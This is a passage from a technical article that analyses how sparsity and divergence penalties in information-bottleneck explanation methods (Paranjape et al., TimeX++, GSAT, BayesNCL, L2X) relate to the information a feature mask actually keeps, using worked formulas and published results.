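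Paranjape and colleagues then drop the second term. They argue that if θ(x) and log p(x) are uncorrelated, its average is rH(X), which training cannot change. But the lack of correlation implies only that the average is the mean keep probability times H(X). Replacing the mean keep probability with r assumes that the mask already keeps the share the prior calls for, and that share is what a size penalty is supposed to control. A mask of all ones passes on the whole document but is independent of the input, so the remaining term penalizes it only for the gap between 1 and r. Paranjape and colleagues notice this problem and fix r below 0.5 to address it.

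The derivation also needs discrete features, such as the symbols in a sentence. For a continuous feature, such as a blood reading, the true divergence from any prior with a density is infinite.

In an appendix experiment, they omit the second term and let the network learn r instead of fixing it. The mask divergence is zero whenever every keep probability equals r, even if both are 1, so the network can keep the whole document without penalty. The share of sentences kept rose to 0.98 on Movies, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and to 0.96 on FEVER, where the task is to judge whether a document supports a claim. When they restored a version of the missing term, the shares fell to 0.45 and 0.14, not far from the 0.40 and 0.20 they had found by tuning. With these shorter explanations, the F1 score fell from 91.0 to 87.0 on Movies and from 88.5 to 85.6 on FEVER.

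The restored term was r times a hand-set constant, not −θ(x) log p(x). This term penalizes a high prior, and the divergence then pushes the mask values down toward the prior. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the loss needs some penalty on mask size, but it doesn't test whether weighting sentences by their entropy would choose better ones.

Learning the prior would be safe with the full second term. If the mask is the same for every input and each feature has its own prior, the best prior for a feature is its keep probability. The mask divergence is then zero, leaving only the entropy-weighted count.

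### What the divergence costs

The mask divergence has a formula that shows how it relates to a count. Writing H(θ) for the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability θ,

D(θ‖r) = θ log((1 − r)/r) − H(θ) + log(1/(1 − r))

The first part is the number of kept features multiplied by log((1 − r)/r). The second part lowers the penalty when the mask is more random, and the last is a constant. The table gives the total in nats.

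| Keep probability θ | Prior 0.1 | Prior 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.105 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 | 0.511 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.758 | 0.368 |
| 1 | 2.303 | 0.693 |

With a prior keep probability of 0.1, a feature that is certain to be kept adds 2.197 nats more to the divergence than one that is certain to be dropped. For a deterministic mask, in which every keep probability is 0 or 1, the divergence is therefore 2.197 nats times the number of kept features, plus a constant. A mask that keeps the same 8 of 81 blood tests for every patient has a divergence of 26.1 nats, even though its choice of tests reveals nothing about any patient. A mask that keeps each test at random with probability 0.1 has a divergence of zero, although it keeps about the same number of tests on average.

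With a prior of 0.5, keeping a feature instead of dropping it changes the penalty by log 1, or zero. Every deterministic mask over the 81 tests therefore has a penalty of 56.1 nats, whether it keeps 8 tests or 80. The penalty is lowest when the mask keeps each test with probability 0.5, so it encourages random masks rather than small ones. With a prior above 0.5, keeping a feature lowers the penalty relative to dropping it.

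The reward for randomness also changes what an optimal mask looks like. Suppose that keeping a certain sentence raises relevance by g nats, whatever else the mask keeps. An L0 penalty makes the decision all or nothing: keep the sentence if g is greater than λ, and drop it otherwise. The divergence gives a graded answer,

θ/(1 − θ) = (r/(1 − r)) × e^(g/β)

so the evidence multiplies the prior odds. Take r = 0.2 and β = 1, and a sentence that settles a question with two equally likely answers, which makes g equal to 0.693. The best keep probability is only 1/3. At β = 0.1 it is 0.996. A useless sentence has g = 0, and its best keep probability is 0.2 at any β. No amount of tuning β will make this penalty discard it.

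This does little harm in Paranjape and colleagues' method, because only the ranking of the sentences matters at test time, and a sentence at 1/3 still outranks one at 0.2. That may be why they found the results insensitive to β, which they left at 1.

*ASSS*, which selects training examples instead of features, uses the same reward. Its loss adds λ times the selection rate and subtracts γ times the entropy of the selection. By the formula above, this equals γ times a divergence from a prior of 1/(1 + e^(λ/γ)), apart from a constant. With γ = 0.01 and λ = 0.02, for example, the hidden prior is 0.12. The entropy term is meant to make the selections more varied. In a small test, it raised the average distance between the subsets from five independent runs from 0.45 to 0.74, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. This variety may be useful for choosing training data, but it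 is a defect in an explanation, because a doctor who runs the same method twice on the same patient should get the same list of features.

### A prior of one half in TimeX++ and GSAT

TimeX++ explains classifiers of time series, such as heart recordings, by marking the readings that matter. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TIMEX++*, give a reason for preferring a count to the compression term. In their example, the label depends on whether a noisy running total exceeds a threshold. The last value of the total settles the label by itself, but it is continuous, so it carries infinite information about the input. The bottleneck prefers the many yes-or-no values that went into the total, although they make a much longer explanation. To avoid this, they replace the compression term with

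α × (mask entropy) + γ × (mask size)

The size penalty keeps the explanation short. The entropy penalty is included to push each keep probability towards 0 or 1, where the decision is certain and its entropy is zero.

Their appendix then rewrites this sum as a divergence from a prior r, which changes the entropy term from +H(θ) to −H(θ). They also treat the average mask size as fixed, much as Paranjape and colleagues did. With r = 0.5, moving a keep probability from 0.5 to 1 lowers the entropy term in the original sum by 0.693 nats and raises the divergence by the same amount. The two expressions cannot be equal, because they put the same masks in opposite orders. The training algorithm uses the divergence.

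Ten of their eleven datasets use a prior of 0.5, and the other, a set of human activity recordings, uses 0.1. The August 2026 version, *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, keeps 0.5 as the default for explanations of this kind and calls it a sparse prior, although at that value the penalty does not favour small masks over large ones. For counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change to get a different prediction, the default is 0.1, which does favour small masks.

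On four synthetic datasets where the relevant readings are known, the 2026 version of TimeX++ nevertheless scores 7% to 19% above the best competing method on area under the precision-recall curve. But this measure depends only on how the mask ranks the readings. The prediction loss raises useful readings above the prior and leaves useless ones near it, so the ranking can be excellent even if the mask keeps about half of the irrelevant readings.

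Liu and colleagues describe r as the parameter that controls sparsity, and they report that the quality of the explanations is stable for values from 0.4 to 0.7. By the formula, the penalty per kept reading falls from 0.41 nats to −0.85 over that range, so it goes from discouraging large masks to encouraging them. Stable scores across such a change suggest that the scores hardly depend on mask size. One score, the average recall over all thresholds from 0 to 1, did fall when r was below 0.4. A lower prior r could cause this just by lowering every entry of the mask, without changing how the entries rank.

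The hard mask made a clearer difference. On one synthetic dataset, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.89 with hard masks, trained using the straight-through estimator, and 0.78 with soft masks. On heart recordings, it was 0.66 with hard masks and 0.62 with soft masks.

*Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (Miao, Liu and Li, 2022) presents GSAT, which uses the same divergence to explain predictions about graphs (networks of nodes and the edges between them). GSAT uses the divergence's reward for randomness deliberately. It adds randomness to the edges to block information irrelevant to the label, and removes the randomness where an edge helps the prediction. Miao and colleagues list dropping the sparsity assumption among its advantages, and the term does not in fact assume sparsity. An edge therefore matters if its keep probability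 has risen well above the prior, whereas the number of edges kept on a given draw mostly reflects the prior itself. The randomness also blocks information only partially, since an irrelevant edge kept in half the draws still delivers, on average, half of its information.

### Differential entropy as a cost in bits

BayesNCL, Cui and colleagues' method for switching image features on and off, trains its switches with the same divergence. In the supporting bound, the penalty for a feature's values is the share of images for which the feature is on, multiplied by C, an upper limit on the feature's differential entropy.

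This fails even for a single feature. Suppose the feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and is on for every image, so its switch has no entropy. Its differential entropy is 0 bits, so C can be 0, and the bound limits the information it carries to 0 bits. Yet even rounded to 256 levels, its value would carry 8 bits. If the network halves the feature's range, the limit drops to −1 bit, which is impossible because mutual information is never negative.

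The bound holds if every feature takes one of L values and C is log₂ L. A feature with 256 levels that is on for a tenth of the images then carries at most 0.8 bits in its values and 0.47 bits in whether it is on. This amounts to counting active features at 8 bits each, then adding a smaller amount for which features are on.

BayesNCL also differs from TimeX++ in how it turns probabilities into a mask. It switches a feature on whenever its probability exceeds 0.5, rather than sampling at random. With a prior of 0.1, a feature can stay off at a probability of 0.1 without adding any divergence, while raising its probability just past 0.5 switches it on and adds about 0.511 nats. The threshold therefore turns the divergence back into a count of kept features, with each adding less than a quarter of what it would at a probability of 1. With a prior of 0.5, the divergence added by switching a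 feature on would also be zero.

Cui and colleagues' results give little support to the idea that fewer active features make a clearer representation. They measured how consistently each feature responds to a single class of image. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, BayesNCL scored 36.1 with half its features active. A version that sampled its switches with random noise kept only 13% active and scored 11.7. The ordinary method, which has no switches, also had a smaller share active than BayesNCL and scored 14.9. Using hard switches mattered more than keeping few features active. On the smaller CIFAR-100 images, replacing the hard switches with soft ones cut the score from 22.0 to 8.5.

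### The 2020 comparison with norm penalties

In 2020, Paranjape and colleagues compared the divergence with two L0 penalties. One was a plain penalty on the number of kept sentences. The other was a capped version,

λ max(0, share kept − r)

which stops once the share falls to the target. All the methods used BERT, a language model of that period, and all kept the same fixed share of sentences at test time. The table sets the capped penalty against the divergence on five tasks, with F1 scores averaged over five runs.

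| Task | Target share | Share kept, capped L0 | Share kept, divergence | F1, capped L0 | F1, divergence | F1, full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 83.3 | 84.7 | 89.5 |
| MultiRC | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 61.7 | 62.1 | 66.8 |
| Movies | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 81.8 | 84.0 | 91.0 |
| BoolQ | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 63.7 | 65.2 | 65.6 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 44.7 | 46.3 | 52.1 |

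The divergence scored highest on all five tasks, by 0.4 to 2.2 points, and the sentences it selected overlapped more with those human annotators had marked. The plain L0 penalty did worse than the capped one on every task.

As expected, the divergence hit its target share, because it penalises keep probabilities both below and above r, while the capped penalty only pushes them down. The capped penalty's undershoot may also explain part of the difference in accuracy. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, the predictor used with the capped penalty was trained on about 4% of the sentences but tested on 20%. Paranjape and colleagues offer another explanation, that the divergence lets the number of kept sentences vary from document to document. On BoolQ, the variance in that number was 1.91 under the divergence and 0.84 under the capped penalty.

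That comparison did not include a fixed budget. Two years later, Shen and colleagues ran LimitedInk on the same five tasks. It scored lower than the divergence penalty on BoolQ, with an F1 of 0.56 against 0.65, but higher on the other four, including 0.90 against 0.84 on Movies and 0.90 against 0.85 on FEVER. However, they had trained five versions of LimitedInk, which kept from 10% to 50% of the text, and used the most accurate one for each task. That version kept 50% of the words on Movies and 40% on FEVER, where the divergence penalty had kept 40% and 20% of the sentences. More text makes the task easier, so the results on Movies and FEVER don't show which penalty is better at a given length.

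### Setting the strength

The weight λ of an L0 penalty is the amount by which a feature must lower the prediction loss to be kept. If λ is 0.01 nats and the global mask is optimal, removing any kept feature and retraining the predictor should raise the loss by at least 0.01 nats. If it doesn't, the search has stopped too early or has kept a duplicate. No feature can lower the loss by more than the entropy of the label, which is 0.58 nats for the COVID-19 outcomes, so a global mask keeps nothing when λ is above that.

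Below the ceiling, the usual method is to train at several strengths, plot accuracy on held-out data against the number of kept features, and take the smallest mask whose accuracy is acceptable. A penalty can skip some mask sizes, as with the four fair bits, where no λ kept exactly one. A fixed budget can reach the skipped sizes. The sweep can be laborious. Paranjape and colleagues found norm penalties sensitive to λ and searched values from 0.0001 to 1. For the divergence penalty, they tuned the prior instead, trying ten values of r from 0.05 to 0.50 for each task and choosing the one whose selected sentences best matched the annotators' on development data.

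A setting that improves accuracy can reduce agreement with annotators. On FEVER, raising r made the predictions more accurate but reduced the overlap with human annotations, because the annotators had marked only a few sentences. On Movies, keeping the entire review gave an overlap score of 47.3, while the best method that learned without annotations, the divergence penalty, scored 39.6. Someone who tunes on overlap alone could therefore end up keeping the whole review.

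Annotations for part of the training data can replace the penalty. Paranjape and colleagues trained the selector to reproduce the marked sentences in 25% of the examples and dropped the divergence penalty. On FEVER, the F1 score rose from 84.7 to 88.8, close to the 89.5 of a model that reads the full input. On MultiRC, a reading comprehension task, the overlap with the annotations rose from 24.3 to 54.4. But such a selector learns what people consider evidence, so it is better suited to explaining the true label than to auditing what a finished model relies on.

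### How short an explanation people can use

A curve of accuracy against size shows how much of the input the network needs, but a human reader may need more. Shen and colleagues tested this with 100 film reviews that LimitedInk had classified correctly. They showed crowd workers only 10% to 50% of the words in each review and asked whether the full review was positive or negative. For comparison, other workers saw the same number of words chosen at random. No one saw the same review twice. The 110 workers completed 1,169 assignments of five reviews each.

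With 10% of the words, people classified reviews correctly 61% of the time from LimitedInk's selection and 63% of the time from random words. Longer selections did better than random words. At 40%, the F1 scores for negative and positive reviews were 0.80 and 0.81, against 0.70 and 0.71 for random words, and the gains levelled off beyond that. Earlier studies had usually kept 10% to 30% of the text on the same dataset. A short selection can mislead readers because a network may need only one telling word. In one example, the selection included "life-affirming" but left out the context that reversed its meaning.

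The two-point deficit at 10% is weak evidence that the selected words were worse than random ones, because the significance test that Shen and colleagues report for that length compares how often people answered "positive" and "negative", not how often they were right. It is safer to conclude that the shortest selections gave no measurable help. The study also covers only one dataset and one method, and the 40% figure comes from film reviews, where much of the text is plot summary. The procedure is easier to apply elsewhere than that figure. A practitioner can show readers masks of several lengths alongside random masks of the same lengths, and choose the shortest selected mask that clearly beats its random counterpart.

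Panousis and Marcos ran a newer human study, on image classifiers that list the concepts behind each decision. They scored each classifier on its sparsity (the share of concepts it leaves out), its accuracy, and its precision (the share of listed concepts that are really in the image), then combined the three into a measure called Clarity. People's trust followed Clarity more closely than it followed any of the three alone. Trust is not the same as understanding, though, and people can trust a bad explanation. In experiments with L1, L0 and random gates, they also found that classifiers of similar accuracy differed markedly in whether the concepts they listed were correct. Comparing penalties therefore means checking which features a mask keeps at each strength, as well as how many.

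## Testing whether the count follows the information in the data

The count is exact for independent discrete features of equal entropy, but real features are seldom independent or equally informative. Before training a selector, researchers can check how much this matters in their own data. They can rank the same masks by the number of features each keeps and by the number of bits each keeps, then compare the two rankings.

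### The procedure

The result depends on the resolution, so the first task is to choose a noise level or rounding step that matters for the application. For a blood test, the laboratory's measurement error is a natural choice, because a doctor can learn nothing from smaller differences.

The next step is to draw masks of several sizes and compute how much information each one keeps. If the features are jointly Gaussian and each carries independent noise of variance σ², there is an exact formula:

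I(X;Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + Σ/σ²)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the kept features, and the I inside the determinant is the identity matrix. Crowley and Esnaola (2024), in *Submodularity of Mutual Information for Multivariate Gaussian Sources with Additive Noise*, studied this formula as a guide to placing sensors in a network. They proved that adding a feature never reduces the information, and that a feature adds no more information to a mask than to a smaller mask inside it. So when one mask contains another, the larger mask never has less information. The test needs masks drawn separately, because growing a single mask one feature at a time would never reveal a case where the count and the information rank two masks in opposite orders.

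Random draws can miss the most informative masks. A greedy search finds good ones by repeatedly adding the feature that contributes the most bits. Crowley and Esnaola apply a standard result which guarantees that a greedy mask of 20 features holds at least 64% of the information in the best 20-feature mask. *Information-Based Calibration of Uncertainty Quantification in Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models* (2026) uses the same kind of guarantee for choosing where to sample an unknown function.

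The sample should also include masks like those the method will produce. *SSplain* (2025), a method for explaining classifiers of retinal images, limits the number of kept pixels or the sum of the mask entries, and also favours masks made of connected segments. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so a connected segment holds less information than the same number of scattered pixels. Suppose each pixel has variance 1 and noise variance 0.01, and the correlation between pixels k steps apart in a row is 0.9^k. Ten adjacent pixels then hold 23.0 bits, less than the 26.0 bits held by eight pixels spaced ten apart.

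For discrete features, the information a fixed mask keeps is the joint entropy of the features it keeps. We can estimate this from how often each combination of values occurs, but only when the mask keeps few features. With 751 patients, the estimate for seven yes-or-no tests is too low by up to about 0.1 bits, but for ten tests the error can approach a full bit.

When the features are not Gaussian but the added noise is, the Gaussian formula still gives an upper bound on the information, because no distribution with the same covariance has more entropy than a Gaussian. The bound can be loose. For example, a yes-or-no test coded as 0 and 1 and split 50:50 has variance 0.25, so with noise variance 0.01 the formula gives 2.35 bits, although the test can carry at most 1 bit. Tests like this need the discrete calculation.

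The last step is to compare how the masks rank by count and by information. Correlating the two across masks of all sizes is too easy a test, because 40 features nearly always hold more information than two. A more useful test is to take pairs of masks whose sizes differ by one feature and find how often the smaller mask holds more bits. The range of information among masks of the same size also matters, because a count treats them as equal.

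This test covers fixed masks. An instance-wise selector also passes on information through its choice of features, which the formula leaves out.

### Gaussian features with correlation and unequal scale

If each feature has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.01, one feature holds ½ log₂ 101, or 3.33 bits. For two features with a correlation of 0.99, the matrix in the formula has 101 on the diagonal and 99 elsewhere. Its determinant is 101² − 99² = 400, so the two features together hold ½ log₂ 400, or 4.32 bits. The table gives this and other cases.

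| Kept features | Count | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One with standard deviation 0.1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| One with standard deviation 1 | 1 | 3.33 |
| Two, independent | 2 | 6.66 |
| Two, correlation 0.99 | 2 | 4.32 |
| Three, all correlations 0.99 | 3 | 5.11 |
| Five, all correlations 0.99 | 5 | 6.48 |
| Six, all correlations 0.99 | 6 | 7.11 |

It takes six of the correlated features to carry more information than two independent ones. The second correlated feature adds 0.99 bits, because the first already predicts most of it. Each later one adds less, approaching half a bit.

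Even an exact copy of a feature adds half a bit here, because the formula gives each feature its own noise, and averaging two noisy readings reduces the noise. This is correct when the two features are separate measurements of the same quantity. But a duplicated column in a spreadsheet has the same noise as the original and adds no information, so duplicated columns should be removed before the test.

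To compare the rankings, suppose a dataset has six features, each with variance 1. Four have pairwise correlations of 0.99, and the other two are each independent of all the others. There are only 64 possible masks, so we can check them all.

| Features kept | Least information (bits) | Most information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 6.66 |
| 3 | 5.11 | 9.99 |
| 4 | 5.82 | 10.98 |
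| 5 | 9.15 | 11.77 |
| 6 | 12.48 | 12.48 |

Across all pairs of masks that keep different numbers of features, the one with fewer features holds more information in only 7% of cases. This rises to 16% when comparing masks of three features with masks of four. Among masks that keep three features, the most informative holds almost twice as much information as the least informative.

Changing the noise level can reverse these rankings. With a noise standard deviation of 0.001 instead of 0.1, three features with correlations of 0.99 hold 24.0 bits and two independent ones hold 19.9, so the count now gives the right order, as expected in the limit of fine resolution. But a test at that resolution does not justify trusting a count when the instruments are accurate only to 0.1.

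### Which masks a count ranks wrongly

A count adds the same penalty for every feature, whereas the compression term penalizes only the information a feature adds to the others, so the count penalizes masks with overlapping features too heavily. Suppose β is 0.05 and λ is 0.17 bits, which makes the two penalties equal for an independent feature. Two independent features then have a penalty of 0.33 bits under both. Five features with correlations of 0.99 have a penalty of 0.32 bits under the compression term but 0.83 under the count. With equal relevance, the five would be chosen over the independent pair under the compression term, but under the count they would need about 0.5 bits more relevance than the pair.

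This could matter for repeated measurements. Five blood pressure readings may predict an outcome better than one blood pressure reading and one other measurement, because averaging removes some of the error. Counting features discourages keeping all five, which is a mistake if the aim is to limit information but not if it is to give a doctor a short list to read.

A count also overstates the information in features that barely vary relative to the noise. Seven independent features with a standard deviation of 0.1 together hold 3.5 bits, about as much as one feature with a standard deviation of 1.

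The relevance term corrects some of these errors, so they have little effect on the chosen mask. A near copy of a kept feature usually adds little relevance, so masks chosen with either penalty tend to leave it out. Methods that score features one at a time lack this correction. Kim and colleagues compared Drop-Bottleneck with a method that ranks features by how much information each one alone gives about the label. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Drop-Bottleneck was over 71% accurate with only four features. The ranking method's accuracy fell from about 68% to about 10% once it kept fewer than 64 features, possibly in part because the top-ranked features overlapped.

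### Soft masks and rescaling

How much information passes through a soft mask depends on whether noise is added before or after it. Multiplying a feature by 0.01 cuts its L1 penalty a hundredfold. If the noise was added before the mask, a predictor can rescale the feature and recover all 3.33 bits. If the noise is added after the mask, the signal's variance is 0.0001 against a noise variance of 0.01, and only about 0.007 bits remain.

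A neural network can easily learn this rescaling in its first layer. *Improve Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks via Weight Scale Shifting Invariant Regularizations* (2020) describes the same problem with weight penalties. Shrinking one layer's weights and enlarging another's can reduce the penalty without changing the network's output.

Small values are therefore a poor sign that a feature is uninformative. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers*, questioned a similar assumption in methods that shrink networks by removing channels, the separate feature maps in a layer. Their method trains some channels to give a constant output, which carries no information however large it is, and then removes those channels.

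Keep probabilities don't have this problem, because dropping a value removes it completely. If every pixel of a 256 × 256 image has a keep probability of 0.01, only about 655 of the 65,536 pixels get through, but even these can be enough for a prediction. Zhmoginov and colleagues point out that low probabilities leave some pixels in place, and that the removal of the others can also be informative.

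Adding noise after the mask limits rescaling, but an L1 penalty still doesn't match the information kept. Multiplying a feature by m leaves ½ log₂(1 + 100m²) bits, so one feature with a mask entry of 1 keeps 3.33 bits, while five independent features with entries of 0.2 together keep 5.80 bits. The L1 penalty is the same in both cases.

Freezing the predictor also prevents it from learning to rescale. Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, do this in LAX, which trains a small module to produce a mask for an existing image classifier. They start from the bottleneck objective but replace the compression term with an entropy computed from the mask alone, by turning the mask entries into shares that add up to 1 and taking the entropy of those shares. They prefer this to an L1 penalty, which they say gives less sharp masks. A mask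 of all ones and a mask of all zeros both give equal shares, so they get the same penalty, although one passes on the whole image and the other nothing. The penalty measures how concentrated the mask is, not how much information the image has where the mask is high.

*Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (2021) also defines a "mask information" and a "mask entropy" from the mask entries, and states that the mask entropy is not the Shannon entropy of the data. Mask entropy is highest when entries are near 0.5, so it is useful for judging whether a mask is sharp. Neither quantity can replace the test above, because both add up separate contributions from each feature and so count in full each of two nearly identical readings taken a moment apart.

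### Evidence from trained networks and images

The strongest evidence against treating features as independent comes from *Gated Information Bottleneck for Generalization in Sequential Environments* (Alesiani, Yu and Yu, 2021). Drop-Bottleneck's bound exceeds the true information by the total correlation of the masked features. Kim and colleagues thought this total correlation could fall during training. Alesiani and colleagues trained a network on MNIST and tracked the dependence among its learned features with two measures. Both stayed far from zero throughout training.

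They also tested the effect of ignoring this dependence. Their method, the Gated Information Bottleneck, masks a network's learned features and penalises the joint entropy of the remaining features. When they replaced the joint entropy with the sum of the features' separate entropies, the network became much less accurate on images altered to fool it.

The first experiment shows that training alone does not make features independent, but Alesiani and colleagues report no such measurement for a network trained with Drop-Bottleneck, whose penalty is supposed to reduce the dependence. The second experiment changed two things at once, because the joint estimate used Rényi entropy, a relative of Shannon entropy, while the separate estimates used Shannon entropy. Resistance to altered images is also only an indirect sign of how well a penalty measures information. The results give good reason to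 test for dependence, but they don't show how far a count would misrank masks on other data.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Phase-space entropy at acquisition reflects downstream learnability*, compared masks of equal size on photographs. They divided each image into 256 patches and kept 64, 16 or 4 of them, either on a regular grid or at random, then trained a network to sort the images into 100 classes.

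| Patches kept | Accuracy, regular grid | Accuracy, random patches |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 26.2% | 30.3% |
| 16 | 13.5% | 18.9% |
| 4 | 9.7% | 10.5% |

Wang and colleagues could predict, without training a network, which pattern would do better. They measured how much each mask changed the entropy of the image's local frequencies, the mixture of fine and coarse detail at each place. The regular grid changed it more, because regular gaps make fine detail look like coarser patterns that aren't in the image. This entropy describes the frequencies within an image, so it is not the compression term. If nearby patches are the most alike, a regular grid should hold at least roughly as much information as random patches. The experiment shows that masks with the same count can differ in how useful they are to a network, but it doesn't show that the grid kept fewer bits.

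The choice of information measure can also change which explanation method scores highest. Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, scored masks on 500 ImageNet photographs by dividing the share of the classifier's confidence that remained after masking by the share of the image's information that remained. Pixel masks with no smoothness requirement scored highest when information was measured with an entropy, but not when it was measured with an L1 norm.

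This entropy describes how the energy of a single image is spread over its pixels or other components. Multiplying the whole mask by 0.01 leaves the entropy unchanged but cuts the L1 norm a hundredfold. Neither measure is mutual information, so the result shows only that two common substitutes for the compression term can disagree. The masks that did best on entropy were bad explanations. They often created edges that weren't in the original image, and in one case these edges formed a barn.

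### Remedies and their costs

If the test shows that correlation is the problem, one remedy is to group the correlated features and give each group a single mask entry. In the six-feature dataset, the four correlated features become one group and the other two stay separate. One group then holds at most 5.82 bits and two groups hold at least 6.66 bits, so a mask with fewer groups never holds more information than one with more groups. Grouping makes the explanation less precise, because it can no longer single out one feature in a group. Someone also has to decide how strong a correlation justifies grouping.

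Keeping one feature from the group makes the count exact in this example, since each of the three remaining features holds 3.33 bits. But it discards the 2.49 bits that the other three correlated features would have added. That loss may be acceptable for near copies, but not for repeated measurements that are useful because they can be averaged.

For images, changing the representation can reduce the overlap. Kolek and colleagues apply the mask to shearlet coefficients, which describe an image as a sum of patterns with different positions, sizes and directions. Shearlets represent edges more efficiently than the wavelets in Kolek's earlier method. The explanation consists of edges and textures instead of whole regions, and its colours can be distorted. The method took five times as long as smooth pixel masks or the wavelet version.

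Features that differ in scale or variety should be weighted. With noise variance 0.01, a feature with a standard deviation of 0.1 should get 0.15 times the weight of one with a standard deviation of 1. Computing these weights takes one pass through the data, but they don't correct for correlation. Five features with standard deviations of 1 and pairwise correlations of 0.99 would still count as 16.6 bits, although together they hold only 6.48.

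Entropy weights also require measuring every feature at the same resolution. Kim and colleagues estimated each feature's entropy using 32 bins. If the bins are scaled to each feature's range, a feature that hardly varies can get the same weight as one that varies a lot. Bins of a fixed width, chosen to match the measurement error, avoid this.

Thresholding a soft mask stops features from getting through with almost no L1 penalty. The Gated Information Bottleneck sets every entry below 0.5 to zero, so a feature can at most halve its penalty before the mask removes it. One version also prevents removed features from returning, which keeps the selection stable but makes early mistakes permanent. Alesiani and colleagues also require a minimum number of features so that the network doesn't remove everything. After any thresholding, the predictor needs retraining or at least retesting.

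The last remedy is to add a fixed amount of noise after the mask. Features multiplied by small mask entries then lose information, but the noise makes prediction harder. If a trainable layer comes before the mask, it can enlarge its outputs until the noise has little effect, so the scale of those outputs has to be fixed as well.

Features in different units need different amounts of noise. *Stochastic Path Planning in Correlated Obstacle Fields* (2025) gives a version of the Gaussian formula that allows this:

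I(X;Z) = ½ [log₂ det(Σ + N) − log₂ det N]

where N is the covariance matrix of the noise. Suppose body temperature has a standard deviation of 1°C and a measurement error of 0.1°C, while blood pressure has a standard deviation of 20 mmHg and an error of 5 mmHg. Temperature then holds 3.33 bits and blood pressure 2.04. With a noise variance of 0.01 for both, blood pressure would appear to hold 7.64 bits, more than twice as much as temperature, only because its unit is small.

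## When the choice of features itself gives away the answer

With an instance-wise mask, the pattern of kept positions can reveal the entire answer. The explanation is then short and the predictions are accurate, but the kept features may be unrelated to the outcome.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained L2X to recognise MNIST digits from a single pixel out of 784, and it classified 96.0% of them correctly. The brightness of one pixel reveals far too little about a digit to explain this accuracy. The selector works out the digit from the full image and encodes it in the position of the pixel it keeps, say one position for a 0 and a different one for a 1. The predictor trains alongside the selector and learns which position stands for which digit.

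The position of a single kept pixel out of 784 can carry log₂ 784, or about 9.6 bits, while identifying one of ten digits takes only about 3.3. The positions of ten kept pixels can carry about 74 bits. Keeping only ten pixels, or even one, therefore puts no useful limit on what the mask can reveal about the label.

Jethani and colleagues proved that such a code is the best solution to the training problem. If Y is a function of X, there are at least as many features as classes, and the penalty rises with each kept feature, then a selector and predictor trained together keep at most one feature at the optimum. Randomness in the labels doesn't prevent such a code, because a pattern of kept features can stand for a set of class probabilities instead of a single class. Masks that keep at most two of 784 pixels come in 307,721 patterns, so the predictor can look up that many different forecasts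 without reading any pixel's value.

### The bottleneck rewards a code for the label

Measuring I(X;Z) exactly instead of counting features would not solve the problem. When Y is a function of X, the bottleneck's best encoder for any β between 0 and 1 outputs only a copy of Y, with an objective value of −(1 − β) H(Y). A global mask usually cannot produce such a copy, but an instance-wise mask can. If the selector keeps a single background pixel that is black in every image, and uses a different one for each digit, the pixel's value carries no information but its position identifies the digit. The masked input then carries 3.3 bits about the image, all of them relevant.

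The example with four fair bits shows this on a small scale. Y is 1 only if X1 and X2 are both 1, and the predictor sees the mask. In the table, "relevance of the values" is how much the kept values reduce uncertainty about Y for a predictor that doesn't know how the selector chose them.

| Mask | Average count | I(X;Z) | Relevance | Relevance of the values | Cost at β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
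| Always keep X1 and X2 | 2 | 2 | 0.811 | 0.811 | −0.211 |
| Keep X1, and X2 only if X1 is 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.811 | 0.811 | −0.361 |
| Keep X1 if Y is 1, otherwise nothing | 0.25 | 0.811 | 0.811 | 0.25 | −0.568 |
| Keep X3 if Y is 1, otherwise nothing | 0.25 | 1.061 | 0.811 | 0 | −0.493 |

The third mask reaches the theoretical minimum, yet its explanations never include X2. The fourth keeps only X3, which is irrelevant, and still has a lower objective value than either honest mask. An exact compression term separates the third mask from the fourth, which a count cannot do, but it still ranks both above the honest masks.

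The problem therefore comes partly from applying the bottleneck to masks. In an explanation, the kept values must also support the prediction by themselves.

The second mask meets this condition even though it changes with the input. Any other mask also meets it if its selector bases each step only on the values already kept.

### What a fixed mask prior penalises

The divergence penalty of Paranjape and colleagues, which compares the mask's distribution with a fixed prior, offers some protection. Its average over inputs is at least I(X;M), the information the mask contains about the input, so it is positive whenever the mask depends on the input. The mask cannot contain more information about Y than about X, so a code that works through the mask alone can lower the prediction loss by at most I(X;M). At β = 1, the value Paranjape and colleagues used, the average penalty on such a code is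 at least as large as the reduction in prediction loss.

With a smaller β, the selector can pass the label to the predictor through its choice of pixels. Suppose the prior keeps each pixel with probability 0.1. The selector reserves ten background pixels, one for each digit, then always keeps the pixel for the image's digit and drops the other nine. The remaining 774 pixels follow the prior and add nothing to the penalty. The divergence is 2.30 nats for the kept pixel and 0.105 for each dropped one, or 3.25 in total. At β = 0.1 this adds only 0.33 nats to the loss, so using the code lowers the total loss whenever the predictor's loss would otherwise be more than that.

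The penalty also applies to masks that don't use their pattern as a code for the answer. In the second row of the table, the pattern reveals X1 and so carries 1 bit about the input, even though the reader learns X1 anyway. Raising β to block a code therefore also discourages explanations that adapt to the patient for good reasons.

### Leaks that combine the pattern with the values

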